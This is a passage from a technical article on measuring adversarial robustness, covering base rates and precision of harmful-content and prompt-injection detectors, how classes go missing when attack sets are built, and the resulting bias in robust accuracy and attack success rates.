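This detector would score almost perfectly if it were tested only on disguised attacks. Adding ordinary harmless prompts would make it look even better, although it blocks 31.4% of the legitimate questions about security. Shire and Kim chose those questions to stress the detector, so that figure is not an estimate of its false-alarm rate in everyday use. A company whose customers often ask about security could still reasonably treat it as a warning.

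Attackers may also cause false alarms on purpose. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin et al., 2026) showed that attackers can make content filters reject harmless images. In NIST's terms, disguising harmful content is an "integrity violation", because it makes the system produce the predictions the attacker wants. Deliberate false alarms also alter predictions, but their purpose is closer to that of an "availability breakdown", which disrupts other people's access to a service.

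A test that attacks only harmful inputs doesn't show how easily an attacker could get harmless inputs flagged, and neither does the false-alarm rate on unaltered inputs. If a competitor or vandal could gain from blocking legitimate users, the tester should also attack the harmless class and report robust accuracy on that class separately.

### How the rarity of harmful inputs changes precision

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of harmful inputs among everything the filter receives. If h is the base rate, r is the robust accuracy on harmful inputs and f is the false-alarm rate on harmless ones, then

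precision = h × r ÷ (h × r + (1 − h) × f).

Suppose a filter still catches 80% of harmful messages when their senders disguise them, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages. The table shows the results for 100,000 messages if half are harmful, as in many test sets, and if only 1% are.

| | Half harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful messages caught | 40,000 | 800 |
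| Harmless messages | 50,000 | 99,000 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,980 |
| Precision | 97.6% | 28.8% |

The filter is equally robust in both columns. About one in 41 of its alarms would be a mistake on the balanced set, compared with about seven in ten when 1% of messages are harmful. The base rate affects precision much more than the attack does here. If the filter caught 95% of harmful messages when nobody disguised them, its precision at a 1% base rate would still be only 32.4%.

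Arp and colleagues describe the "base rate fallacy", the mistake of overlooking this effect when interpreting results. In their example, a detector catches 99% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. With 100 harmless inputs for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. Shire and Kim calculated that their best detector's precision falls from 89% when one input in ten is an attack to 43% when one in 100 is, and to 7% when one in 1,000 is.

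Kan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on real apps. They kept the malware in their test set fixed and removed harmless apps at random, which raised the share of malware from 10% to as much as 90%. The detectors caught about the same share of the malware, but their precision rose, and so did their F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malware caught. One detector, which they had trained on data with 90% malware, went from an F1 score of 0.39 to 0.84 without any change to the detector itself.

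A balanced test set can be a reasonable choice. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) uses a dataset with 50.9% harmful prompts to keep class imbalance from making accuracy misleading. If harmful prompts were rare in the test set, a filter that labeled every prompt harmless would still score high accuracy. But a precision or F1 score from a balanced set does not carry over to a service where harmful prompts are rare.

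The class balance can change a ranking. On a group of public benchmarks, Ovalle and colleagues' filter had a slightly lower average F1 than the best general-purpose model. When they balanced the classes by repeating examples of the rarer class, their filter ranked first.

Robust accuracy on the harmful class and the false-alarm rate on the harmless class do not directly depend on the mix of classes in the test set, because each uses examples from only one class. Tang and Li's three datasets contain about 50%, 17% and 13% spam, but these shares do not directly affect the proportion of spam that a filter misses. If a tester reports the two rates separately, readers can calculate precision for their own base rate.

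The two rates need to come from the same threshold, so several recent evaluations fix a maximum false-alarm rate and then measure how many harmful inputs the filter catches. *ExpGuard* uses limits of 1% and 5%. Ovalle and colleagues compared their filter with a general-purpose model. The two had almost the same F1 on harmful requests (88.8% and 88.5%), but with a 5% limit their filter caught 78.6% of those requests and the general-purpose model only 46.6%.

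*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) limits prompt-injection detectors to a 1% false-positive rate because a system that checks every tool output sees far more harmless outputs than attacks. It sets the threshold on the same harmless examples it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. In a robustness test, the tester should set the threshold on separate harmless inputs and keep it fixed while attacking the harmful ones.

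## Where classes drop out as an attack set is built

An attack set needs examples from every class that has weight in the reference mix. But testers rarely attack all their labelled data. They sample it, filter it and sometimes combine it with other data, and each step can shrink some classes more than others. Few attack sets go through all the steps in this table.

| Step | Classes that lose most |
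|---|---|
| Choosing the source data | Classes that are rare in the data |
| Drawing a random sample | Rare classes, and any class if the sample is small |
| Keeping examples the model classifies correctly | Classes the model finds hard |
| Keeping attacks that succeed | Classes the model defends well |
| Keeping examples that survive an attack | Classes the model defends badly |
| Checking examples by hand | Classes with overlapping names or unusual pictures |
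| Merging data with different labels | Classes that one source lacks, and small groups |

A class can end up empty or thin, which means that it has too few examples for a useful estimate of its own.

### Imbalance in the source data

Few datasets are as balanced as the CIFAR-10 test set and the ImageNet validation set. ImageNet's own training set has between 732 and 1,300 images per class, so a tester who drew source examples from it would start with some classes almost twice as large as others.

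A less balanced source can leave a class underrepresented before the tester draws or filters anything. Suppose the tester's labelled data for the classifier with four classes, A to D, contain 2,000 examples: 1,000 of A, 600 of B, 360 of C and 40 of D. Class D is then 2% of the data, compared with 10% of the inputs the classifier receives in use.

### What a random draw leaves out

Suppose the source data contain N examples, of which N_k belong to class k, and the tester draws n of them at random. The chance that class k is missing from the draw is

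C(N − N_k, n) ÷ C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If each class is a small part of the data, this is very close to

(1 − n/N)^N_k,

because each of the class's N_k examples has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the draw. Adding up these chances over all classes gives the expected number of empty classes.

If a tester randomly draws 1,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, each image has a 98% chance of being left out. Each class has 50 images, so the chance that all of them are left out is about 0.98^50, or 0.364. About 364 of the 1,000 classes will therefore have no images in the sample.

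| Images drawn | Expected empty classes | Expected classes with one image |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 364 | 372 |
| 2,000 | 130 | 271 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 29 |
| 10,000 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

When an attack set averages one image per class, more than a third of the classes have no images. At 5,000 images, almost every class has at least one, but about 107 classes have only one or two.

Rare classes are the most likely to go missing. If the tester in the four-class example draws 100 of the 2,000 examples, the sample has a 13% chance of containing no example of D. The chance of missing A, B or C is close to zero.

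RobustBench's fixed subset of 5,000 ImageNet images is a draw of this kind. Croce and colleagues published the image IDs, but they do not mention balancing the subset by class or report how many classes it covers. The formula predicts about 995, and the chance that a random draw of 5,000 images includes all 1,000 classes is below 1%. Matching the IDs to their labels would give the exact number. Every model in the ranking is tested on the same images, which keeps the comparison between models fair, but the results provide no evidence about any missing classes.

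The formula is less informative about another common test set, which comes from a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the organisers wanted images that entrants could not already have tuned their programs to, so they collected ones that had never appeared in a public dataset. They labelled these with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand, which produced 1,000 images for development and 5,000 for the final round.

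Kurakin and colleagues do not mention class balance or the number of classes in their account of the dataset. A set of 1,000 images could cover all 1,000 classes, but if each image were equally likely to come from any class, about 368 classes would be empty. If some classes were more likely than others, more would be empty. The labelling method may also have favoured images that are easy for a classifier, depending on what the organisers did with images whose automatic label was wrong. Users of the development set should count its labels before describing a result as "ImageNet robustness".

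Some researchers check class coverage when they sample images. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) used 20,480 ImageNet validation images and made sure that every class appeared, though not equally often. A random draw of that size would almost certainly include every class, so the check was hardly necessary. It matters far more for a sample of 1,000 or 2,000 images.

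### Keeping only examples the model gets right

A tester can avoid missing a class by chance by taking a fixed number of images from each one. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) picked one validation image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and used the same 1,000 images for all their ImageNet models.

For each model, they then kept only the images it classified correctly, because attack success rate is calculated only on those images. One adversarially trained model classified 731 images correctly. The set had one image per class, so the result for that model covers 731 classes and omits the other 269.

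The missing classes also differ from model to model. Shirian and colleagues note that models can correctly classify different images even when they share the same starting set. Two models' attack success rates from the same 1,000 images may therefore cover different classes.

A class is much less likely to end up empty if testers take more images from each class. With five images, a class that the model classifies correctly half the time has about a 3% chance of losing them all. Testers who report robust accuracy don't need to filter out misclassified images.

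The filter changes the class mix even if no class disappears. We can calculate the change for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Xu and colleagues tested by converting their percentages into counts, since the test set has 1,000 images per class.

| Source class | Test images | Correct before the attack | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1,000 | 652 | 479 | 173 |
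| Dog | 1,000 | 731 | 395 | 336 |
| Ship | 1,000 | 936 | 344 | 592 |
| Car | 1,000 | 939 | 282 | 657 |

Keeping only the images that the classifier labels correctly turns equal numbers of cats and cars into about 1.4 cars for every cat. The loss is much greater in harder datasets. In Jin and colleagues' tests on Tiny-ImageNet, the worst class had an accuracy of 26% before any attack, so only 13 of its 50 test images would remain.

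Some testers keep only the examples that several models all classify correctly, which removes even more of the hard classes. Suppose three models each classify 90% of one class and 50% of another correctly. If they all misclassify the same images, 90% and 50% of the two classes remain. If their errors are independent, 73% and 12.5% remain. Real models usually fall somewhere in between, because their errors tend to overlap but not completely.

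### Keeping only attacks that succeed

A tester who wants a fixed set of adversarial examples to try on other models may discard the attacks that failed. This filter shifts the class mix the other way, toward weak classes, because attacks succeed on them more often. In the CIFAR-10 table, the successful attacks include 1.7 cat images for every car image.

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built *MAD*, a collection of this kind, by running 30 attacks against an 18-layer network with ordinary training. They attacked the test images of CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, and kept only the attacked images that fooled the network, so its accuracy on the collection is 0%.

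Some attacks produced too few successes to be useful. Peng and colleagues removed eight of the 30 attacks from the MNIST part and one from the CIFAR-10 part, leaving 22 and 29. They removed one of the eight, a fast single-step attack called FFGSM, because it had produced very few examples in the eighth class, which left the classes unbalanced.

The class had few adversarial images because the attack rarely worked on it, not because source images were scarce. MNIST has roughly 1,000 test images of each digit. Peng and colleagues kept the collection balanced by removing the whole attack, but this also discarded its successes in the other nine classes. Readers can't tell from the finished collection that the attack worked unusually poorly on one class. A tester could instead keep the attack and publish the number of attempts and successes for each class.

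Another version of the filter keeps only transferable attacks, which also fool models they were not made for. AdvGLUE, a benchmark of altered text, uses this version. Each example must then fool every model in the filter, so a class can end up with few examples if even one of those models is robust to attacks on it.

### How a million photographs left 396 classes empty

The clearest count of lost classes comes from *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (Pestana, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which kept images that are hard to attack rather than easy ones. The study aimed to show that some images are naturally hard to attack, and that a test set with many of them makes a defence look better than it is.

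They used keywords to search the photo-sharing site Flickr and sought 1,000 photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They took only pictures from the previous two years, so that few or none would already be in ImageNet. The collection therefore started out large and roughly balanced. Two filters followed:

| Stage | Photographs left | Share of the original million |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr search | about 1,000,000 | 100% |
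| Three models all give the correct label | 434,337 | 43% |
| All three still correct after a mild attack | 15,554 | 1.6% |

The three models were DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, all widely used image networks with ordinary training. The attack was projected gradient descent with a bound of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 2.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, well below the bound of 4 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

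The search began with about 1,000 pictures for each of 1,000 classes. The 15,554 photographs that survived came from 604 classes, leaving 396 empty. The mean was about 26 photographs per remaining class, but the median was only 7. Half of the remaining classes therefore had at most 7 photographs each, or at most 2,114 in total, and the other 302 classes supplied at least 86% of the set.

Pestana and colleagues give the number of classes only for the final set, so it is unclear how many were already empty before the attack. Some classes may have been lost for reasons unrelated to robustness. For example, a search for "crane" can return both birds and building machinery, which are separate ImageNet classes. The models would correctly reject many of the pictures collected for either class. The 396 empty classes are therefore not a list of the classes easiest to attack.

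Pestana and colleagues then compared random ImageNet images with images from their robust collection. They made three pairs of sets, with 5,000 images in each set, and got almost the same results for all three pairs. The table gives the accuracies for the first pair under projected gradient descent. VGG is another widely used image network.

| Model | Images | No attack | Bound 0.01 | Bound 0.02 | Bound 0.04 |
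|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Random | 71.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| VGG | Robust | 99.2% | 54.1% | 26.1% | 10.9% |
| ResNet | Random | 75.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet | Robust | 100% | 99.8% | 45.0% | 17.7% |
| DenseNet | Random | 74.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet | Robust | 100% | 100% | 54.6% | 22.9% |

The robust images were selected using ResNet and DenseNet, so these models' scores of almost 100% at the 0.01 bound only confirm that the filter worked. VGG was not used in the selection, so its rise from 0% to 54.1% is better evidence that the choice of images alone can make an undefended model look fairly robust.

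The comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the class mix. The robust sets leave out 396 classes and take most of their images from a few hundred others, but they also contain the easiest images within each class. To separate the two effects, a tester could draw random images from the same 604 classes in the same proportions. If VGG still scored close to 0% on these random images, the class mix would explain little of the gap.

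### Comparing the same classes in ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by design. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 7,500 unaltered photographs for it that existing classifiers get wrong, an average of 37.5 per class.

According to *Tight Clusters Make Specialized Experts* (2025), the 200 classes were chosen to cover most of ImageNet's broad categories and to be distinct enough that confusing any two would be an egregious error, unlike mistaking one breed of dog for a similar breed.

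ImageNet-A includes only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the gap between a model's ordinary ImageNet accuracy and its ImageNet-A accuracy reflects both harder photographs and a smaller set of classes. Suppose a model scores 80% on the full ImageNet validation set, 90% on the validation images from those 200 classes, and 10% on ImageNet-A. The harder photographs lower its accuracy by 80 points, but subtracting its ImageNet-A score from its full validation score gives a drop of 70.

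*Validation and Benchmark Results*, a page of scores for ImageNet models, correctly calculates each model's drop on ImageNet-A relative to its score on the same 200 classes of the ordinary validation set. Both runs also need to use the same list of possible answers, since choosing among 200 classes is easier than among 1,000.

The same method works for any attack set with empty classes. If a set covers 604 classes, the accuracy before the attack should also be measured on only those 604.

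### Human checks

People often inspect source images or finished attacks to check that the label is right and the image is suitable. Most classes lose a few examples this way, but some lose nearly all.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) documents these losses step by step. It presents a method for testing whether people notice the changes made by attacks that set no numerical limit on the change, such as recolouring part of a photograph. The method needs original images that look unmodified and have one clear label. Fazlija and colleagues started with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and aimed for three good ones per class.

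| Step | Images left | Classes that ran short |
|---|---|---|
| Full validation set | 50,000 | None |
| Exactly one ImageNet object in the picture | 39,394 | 4 with fewer than five images |
| Up to five easy images that a robust model gets right | 4,951 | 12 more with fewer than five |
| Human inspection, with replacements | 2,966 | 5 empty, 13 with one or two images |

The first step used labels that other researchers had reassessed. The four classes left with too few pictures were "sunglass", "sunglasses", "notebook" and "screen". ImageNet treats "sunglass" and "sunglasses" as separate classes, although a picture of one nearly always shows the other, which is probably why a rule of one object per picture removed almost all of them. Collecting more photographs would not fix this, because the problem is in the list of classes.

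In the last step, people rejected images with watermarks, coloured borders, filters and other signs of editing. Only 447 of the 1,000 classes came through unchanged. One class, websites, disappeared completely because its images are screenshots and the study needed photographs.

The final set still covers 995 classes, compared with 604 in Pestana and colleagues' collection, mainly because Fazlija and colleagues worked class by class. For 72 classes with fewer than three images, they looked for more that the model classified correctly. They added 109 images and brought 55 of those classes up to three. Their purpose also made the task easier, since they needed only three images per class and did not require the model to still classify them correctly after an attack.

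Fazlija and colleagues considered the NIPS 2017 images but rejected them, partly because some have watermarks or look edited. If they had applied their human check to that set without replacing the images that failed, the set would have lost more images, perhaps including the only image in some classes.

A check after the attack can also remove examples from a class. For example, people checking altered reviews may discard one whose new wording no longer sounds clearly positive or negative. Each decision is reasonable, but a class whose meaning depends on a few words could lose most of its attacks.

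### Merging data with different labels

Testers sometimes merge small classes into larger ones, or build one attack set from several sources. Either can change the class mix even when testers remove no examples.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used a reduced version of ImageNet because adversarial training on the full dataset took too much computation. It combined similar classes into broad groups such as "dog", "bird" and "frog". The dog group contains 118 of the original classes and the frog group three. With 50 validation images per original class, this gives 5,900 dog images and 150 frog images. Across the nine groups in its list, dogs make up 58% of the images and frogs 1.5%.

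The original classes were all the same size, but robust accuracy on the merged set depends mainly on the dog images. A tester who drew 200 images at random would get three frog images on average, and none about 5% of the time.

When sources are combined, their lists of classes may not match. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) describes a test set for object detectors, which find and label objects in a picture. Its images came from OpenImages, which has 600 classes, but the detectors used the 80 classes of another dataset, MSCOCO. The two lists do not correspond, so matching classes by name alone would have lost some objects.

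The labels in OpenImages are also incomplete. If a picture shows a horse and a pig, but "pig" was not among the labels in the first round of annotation, only the horse has a label. A tester who counted labels would therefore undercount the pigs in the set. The dataset's creators solved both problems by relabelling the selected images with all 80 MSCOCO classes.

When new labelling is too expensive, testers who merge datasets often keep only the labels that all sources share. Suppose one source divides harmful messages into 14 categories and another marks them only as harmful. The merged set has a single harmful class, so nobody can tell from its labels whether any of the 14 categories is empty. Keeping each example's original label and source in separate columns avoids this loss.

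### A count table for the tester

A tester can catch all these losses by counting the examples in each class after every step. The table below shows these counts for the four-class example. The tester draws 200 of the 2,000 labelled examples and attacks them. To make a fixed set for testing other models, the tester keeps only the successful attacks and asks reviewers to check them. For simplicity, the random draw matches the source proportions exactly, and the attack results match the classifier's true robust accuracies, rounded to whole examples.

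| Class | Source data | Random draw | Correct before the attack | Attack succeeds | Passes human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 20 | 19 |
| B | 600 | 60 | 48 | 12 | 11 |
| C | 360 | 36 | 27 | 13 | 12 |
| D | 40 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 200 | 167 | 47 | 42 |

The rows should come from the classifier's list of classes. Software that counts the labels in a file usually skips any label that does not occur, so class D would be missing from the last count instead of appearing as a zero. If a count depends on the model, as the third and fourth do here, each model needs its own table. Targeted attacks need a second table for the target classes.

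Class C grows from 18% of the draw to 28% of the successful attacks because the classifier is less robust on it than on A or B. Class D disappears at the human check, where reviewers rejected its last two examples, but this is mainly because the source data has so few examples of D that a draw of 200 included only four. More lenient reviewers could have kept two examples at most, whereas attacking all 40 examples of D would have produced about 16 successful attacks for them to check.

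## What missing and thin classes do to the estimate

If an attack set has a different class mix from the reference mix, its overall robust accuracy is usually wrong. Let q_k be class k's share of the attack set and p_k its weight in the reference mix. The attack set estimates the sum of q_k × r_k, but the tester wants the sum of p_k × r_k. The difference is the bias:

bias = the sum, over all classes, of (q_k − p_k) × r_k.

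Suppose filtering leaves the four-class example with an attack set of 55% A, 35% B, 10% C and no D. The tester wants the result for the mix of classes the classifier receives in use.

| Class | Reference mix | Attack set | Robust accuracy | Effect on the result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 55% | 70% | +10.5 |
| B | 30% | 35% | 60% | +3.0 |
| C | 20% | 10% | 40% | −4.0 |
| D | 10% | 0% | 10% | −1.0 |
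| Total | 100% | 100% | | +8.5 |

The tester reports a robust accuracy of 63.5% for a classifier whose true figure is 55%. The error in worst-class robust accuracy is larger. The attack set leaves out class D, whose true value is 10%, so the tester reports the 40% of class C, the lowest class in the set. Leaving out a class can never lower worst-class robust accuracy.

The bias is zero if the shares match, or if every class is equally robust. It can also be zero by chance, when the effects of different classes cancel out.

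A tester who doesn't know the robust accuracy of each class can still limit how large the bias could be. The bias is at most the total excess share of the overrepresented classes, multiplied by the gap in robust accuracy between the best and worst classes. In the example, the shares of A and B are too large by a total of 20 percentage points, and the gap is 60 points, so the bias is at most 12 points. On CIFAR-10, where the gap is often close to 50 points, a total excess of 10 percentage points could shift the result by up to about 5 points.

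A larger attack set with the same class mix narrows the confidence interval but does not correct the bias. With 100 examples, the usual 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 63.5% runs from about 54% to 73%, which includes the true 55%. With 10,000 examples, it runs from 62.6% to 64.4%, which is more than seven points above the true value.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) makes the same distinction for tests that try to make language models comply with harmful requests. It treats each attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that depends on which harmful requests the test is supposed to represent. Confidence intervals account for random sampling error, but they do not correct for a sample that represents a different set of requests.

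The equal-weight average avoids this bias as long as no class is empty. Using constructed data without attacks, *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) shows that changing the class shares while keeping performance on each class fixed changes plain accuracy but not balanced accuracy.

### Changed rankings

Testing every model on the same attack set does not remove the bias from a comparison, because robust accuracy in each class varies between models. Suppose we compare the example classifier with another whose robust accuracies on classes A to D are 62, 55, 45 and 40%.

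| Class mix | Example classifier | Rival | Example classifier's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered attack set | 63.5% | 57.8% | +5.7 |
| Met in use | 55.0% | 54.3% | +0.7 |
| Equal weights | 45.0% | 50.5% | −5.5 |

The filtered set overestimates the example classifier's robustness by 8.5 points and the rival's by only 3.5, because the rival's robustness varies less between classes. The two are almost level on the class mix met in use, and the rival is clearly ahead if each class counts equally, but the filtered result makes the example classifier look clearly better.

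Published results can change order in the same way. Li and Liu (2023), who introduced worst-class adversarial training in *WAT*, found that it had lower average robust accuracy than TRADES on CIFAR-10 (46.0% against 48.6%) but higher worst-class robust accuracy (30.1% against 21.7%). Jin and colleagues later measured the same trade-off against TRADES.

If the same class is weakest for both networks, removing it raises the average to 51.6% for TRADES and 47.8% for worst-class training, so TRADES's lead grows from 2.6 to 3.8 points. Under the same assumption, worst-class training would have the higher average if that class made up more than about 31% of the attack set.

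Two models are closer together in the per-class scores from Shah and colleagues, which are guarantees and not accuracies under attack. The models listed as Augustin2020 and Gowal_extra average 0.488 and 0.480 respectively, but score 0.218 and 0.288 on cats. If cats were a third of the images instead of a tenth, Gowal_extra would lead by 0.430 to 0.418.

Shah and colleagues also ranked the models by the average minus half the gap between the best and worst class. Augustin2020 fell from second place to fifth in this ranking.

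### Ranges for empty classes

An attack set contains no information about how robust the classifier is on an empty class. Without further data or assumptions, the tester can only say that robust accuracy on that class is between 0% and 100%, which gives a range for the overall result.

Suppose the tester in the example knows the robust accuracy of A, B and C exactly but has no attacks on D. The three tested classes contribute 28 + 18 + 8 = 54 points. D has a weight of 10%, so it can add between 0 and 10 points, and the overall robust accuracy is between 54% and 64%. The width of the range is always the total weight of the untested classes. With equal weights, D counts for a quarter of the result and the range is 42.5% to 67.5%.

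Many testers would instead drop D and rescale the other weights, which gives 54 ÷ 0.9 = 60%. This assumes that D is as robust as the average of the other classes. That often overestimates D's robustness, because the filters described earlier tend to remove classes that the model often misclassifies.

A class's robust accuracy can be at or near zero, the bottom of the range. Li and Liu found that a TRADES network averaging 23.6% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack had a robust accuracy of 1% on its worst class. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) found a CIFAR-100 class with zero robust accuracy after adversarial training.

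Testing the classifier on unaltered examples of the missing class can lower the top of the range, because robust accuracy on a class can't exceed accuracy before the attack. If the example classifier gets half of D's unaltered examples right, D adds at most 5 points and the range narrows to between 54% and 59%. This takes very little work, because it needs labelled examples but no attacks.

Ranges can also show whether an empty class could change a ranking. If D is untested for both models, the example classifier is between 54% and 64% and the rival between 50.3% and 60.3%. These ranges overlap, but it is more useful to calculate how much better the rival would have to be on D to overtake the example classifier. On the class mix met in use, the rival trails by 3.7 points on the three tested classes, and D has a weight of 10%, so the rival would need a lead of more than 37 points on D. With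 equal weights, a lead of more than 8 points would be enough. The rival's true lead on D is 30 points, so it loses on the class mix met in use and wins with equal weights.

### Class weights hidden in attack success rate

Because attack success rate leaves out examples the model misclassified before the attack, it gives more weight to classes the model classifies more accurately. Even when the attack set matches the reference mix, the pooled rate (one rate over all the remaining examples) weights class k in proportion to p_k × a_k, where a_k is the accuracy on class k before the attack.

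Suppose an attack set has 100 examples from each of two classes. The model correctly classifies 95 examples from the first class and 50 from the second. Attacks succeed on 19 of those 95 examples (20%) and 40 of those 50 (80%). The pooled attack success rate is 59/145, or 41%, but the equal-weight average of the two class rates is 50%.

The pooled rate accurately measures the share of the model's correct answers that the attack made wrong. But a_k differs between models, so two pooled rates from the same attack set can reflect different class mixes. The table adds a second model, Y, that is much more accurate on the hard class and slightly harder to attack on both classes.

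| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before attack, easy class | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy before attack, hard class | 50% | 90% |
| Attack success rate, easy class | 20% | 18% |
| Attack success rate, hard class | 80% | 75% |
| Pooled attack success rate | 41% | 46% |
| Equal-weight attack success rate | 50% | 46.5% |
| Robust accuracy | 43% | 50% |

Model Y resists attack better in both classes and has a higher robust accuracy, yet its pooled attack success rate is worse. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. It happens here because Y's extra correct answers are all in the hard class, where attacks usually succeed.

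There is still a good reason to attack only the examples a model gets right. Otherwise, a mistake after the attack could come from a lack of ability instead of a lack of robustness. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) argue for this filter in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which measured how easily attackers could fool language models of different sizes, mostly on tasks with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam.

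*RobustBlack* (2024) prefers attack success rate because robust accuracy depends as much on a model's initial accuracy as on its robustness. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) calculates the rate on the examples each model classifies correctly "to ensure comparability" between defences with different accuracies.

Howe and colleagues are right that an error made before the attack is not evidence of the attack's effect. Filtering out such errors also does little harm when accuracy is high. In the spam task, their smallest and largest models classified at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly, so filtering removed at most 2% of the examples.

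The filter has a much larger effect on the "Harmless" task, in which the model reads two conversations and picks the one where an AI assistant is more harmless. Accuracy before the attack was as low as 59.4% for the smallest model in one family, and it was 71.0% for the largest model in another. The filter therefore removed about 41% of the examples for the first model and 29% for the second, and the removed examples may differ between the two.

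The filter doesn't fully separate ability from robustness on this task either, since a model that guesses between two answers is right half the time. Suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. An accuracy of 59.4% would then mean that it knows about 19% of the answers and guesses another 41% correctly. About two-thirds of the examples that pass the filter would be lucky guesses, which a very small change could overturn. This estimate is rough because real models have degrees of confidence, but many of the examples that pass probably still reflect a lack of ability.

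Howe and colleagues also tested whether attacks could make models answer harmful requests, using only requests that the model had refused beforehand. The smallest model refused about 56% of them and the largest about 98%. The requests that the smallest model refused were probably the most obviously harmful ones, so its test may have been easier to pass. Larger models were still more robust, so their true advantage may be greater than the published one.

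Testers can keep the distinction that Howe and colleagues want by calculating it separately for each class. If s_k is the attack success rate in class k, the earlier conversion between attack success rate and robust accuracy becomes

r_k = a_k × (1 − s_k).

Here a_k measures a model's ability on class k, and s_k measures how often the attack overturns a correct answer in that class. Averaging s_k across classes with the same fixed weights for every model removes the hidden class weights, although two models may still classify different examples correctly within a class.

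Using only examples that both models classify correctly also gives them the same class mix, but the extra filtering may take that mix further from the reference mix.

A tester should publish at least the accuracy before the attack, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommended, and the number of examples behind each rate. *JevBreak* (2026) reports both for several models tested on the same 240 records. GLiNER2.5 classified only 65% of the records correctly before any attack, so its attack success rate covers 156 records. The rate for JEV 1.14, the most accurate model, covers 238. *JevBreak* also reports accuracy under attack on all 240 records, so the figures for GLiNER2.5 (0%) and JEV 1.14 (39.6%) are directly comparable.

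### Error in small classes

Suppose a classifier withstands all five attacks on a thin class. If its true failure rate were 45%, the chance of withstanding all five would be 0.55^5, or about 5%. The tester can therefore rule out only failure rates above 45% at 95% confidence.

The table shows how the estimate improves with more examples. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval when the classifier withstands 60% of the attacks.

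| Examples in the class | Highest plausible failure rate if all attacks fail | Interval for a measured robust accuracy of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 15–95% |
| 10 | 26% | 26–88% |
| 50 | 6% | 45–74% |
| 100 | 3% | 50–70% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 57–63% |

Results for single classes are fairly precise on CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class. They are rough on the full ImageNet validation set, which has 50 per class, and almost useless on RobustBench's ImageNet subset, which has about five.

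In the four-class example, a draw of 200 contained only four examples of D. Each one changes D's measured robust accuracy by 25 percentage points, so the tester could get 0% or 25% but never the true 10%. There is a 66% chance that all four attacks succeed and D scores 0%.

Thin classes also tend to distort worst-class robust accuracy by lowering the measured figure, the opposite of the effect of empty classes. If there were 1,000 classes with five images each, and each class had a true robust accuracy of 60%, about 10 classes would score 0% and about 78 would score 100% by chance. A tester would report a worst-class robust accuracy of 0% and a gap of 100 points between classes that do not differ. With 50 images per class, the lowest score would still be roughly 38%.

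A tester looking for the weakest of many classes therefore needs wider margins of error than one testing a single class chosen in advance. Shah and colleagues derived margins that hold for all classes at once. On a scale from 0 to 1.25, their margin is ±0.07 for 10 classes with 1,000 samples each. For 1,000 classes with 50 samples each, it is ±0.41, about a third of the scale. The formula is conservative, so the real errors would usually be smaller.

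A class can also have fewer useful examples than its count suggests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 harmful requests, ten in each of 16 categories. An earlier study using this set reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in the political activities category, at over 80%. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy, they found that one clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The 80% figure therefore comes largely from requests that a model might reasonably have answered.

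### How much the choice of source images matters

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) measured how much results can vary with the choice of images. They kept the 19,025 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images that seven models all classified correctly. They then made adversarial examples with one model, using a perturbation bound of 38/255, and tested whether these fooled the others. That bound is far looser than the usual 4/255 or 8/255.

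To see how much the selection mattered, they drew 1,000 of the 19,025 images at random, recorded the attack success rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. They chose 1,000 because it seemed to be the most common sample size in published ImageNet studies. They reported that the lowest and highest draws differed by up to 12.5 points, and concluded that even random sampling can produce conflicting results.

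Random sampling would produce a gap this large even if every image were equally easy to attack, so the gap is not evidence that images differ. For success rates between 30% and 50%, the result from a draw of 1,000 images has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The highest and lowest of 10,000 draws would typically be 7.7 standard deviations apart, or about 11 to 12 points. A single draw should fall within about 3 points of the full result 95% of the time.

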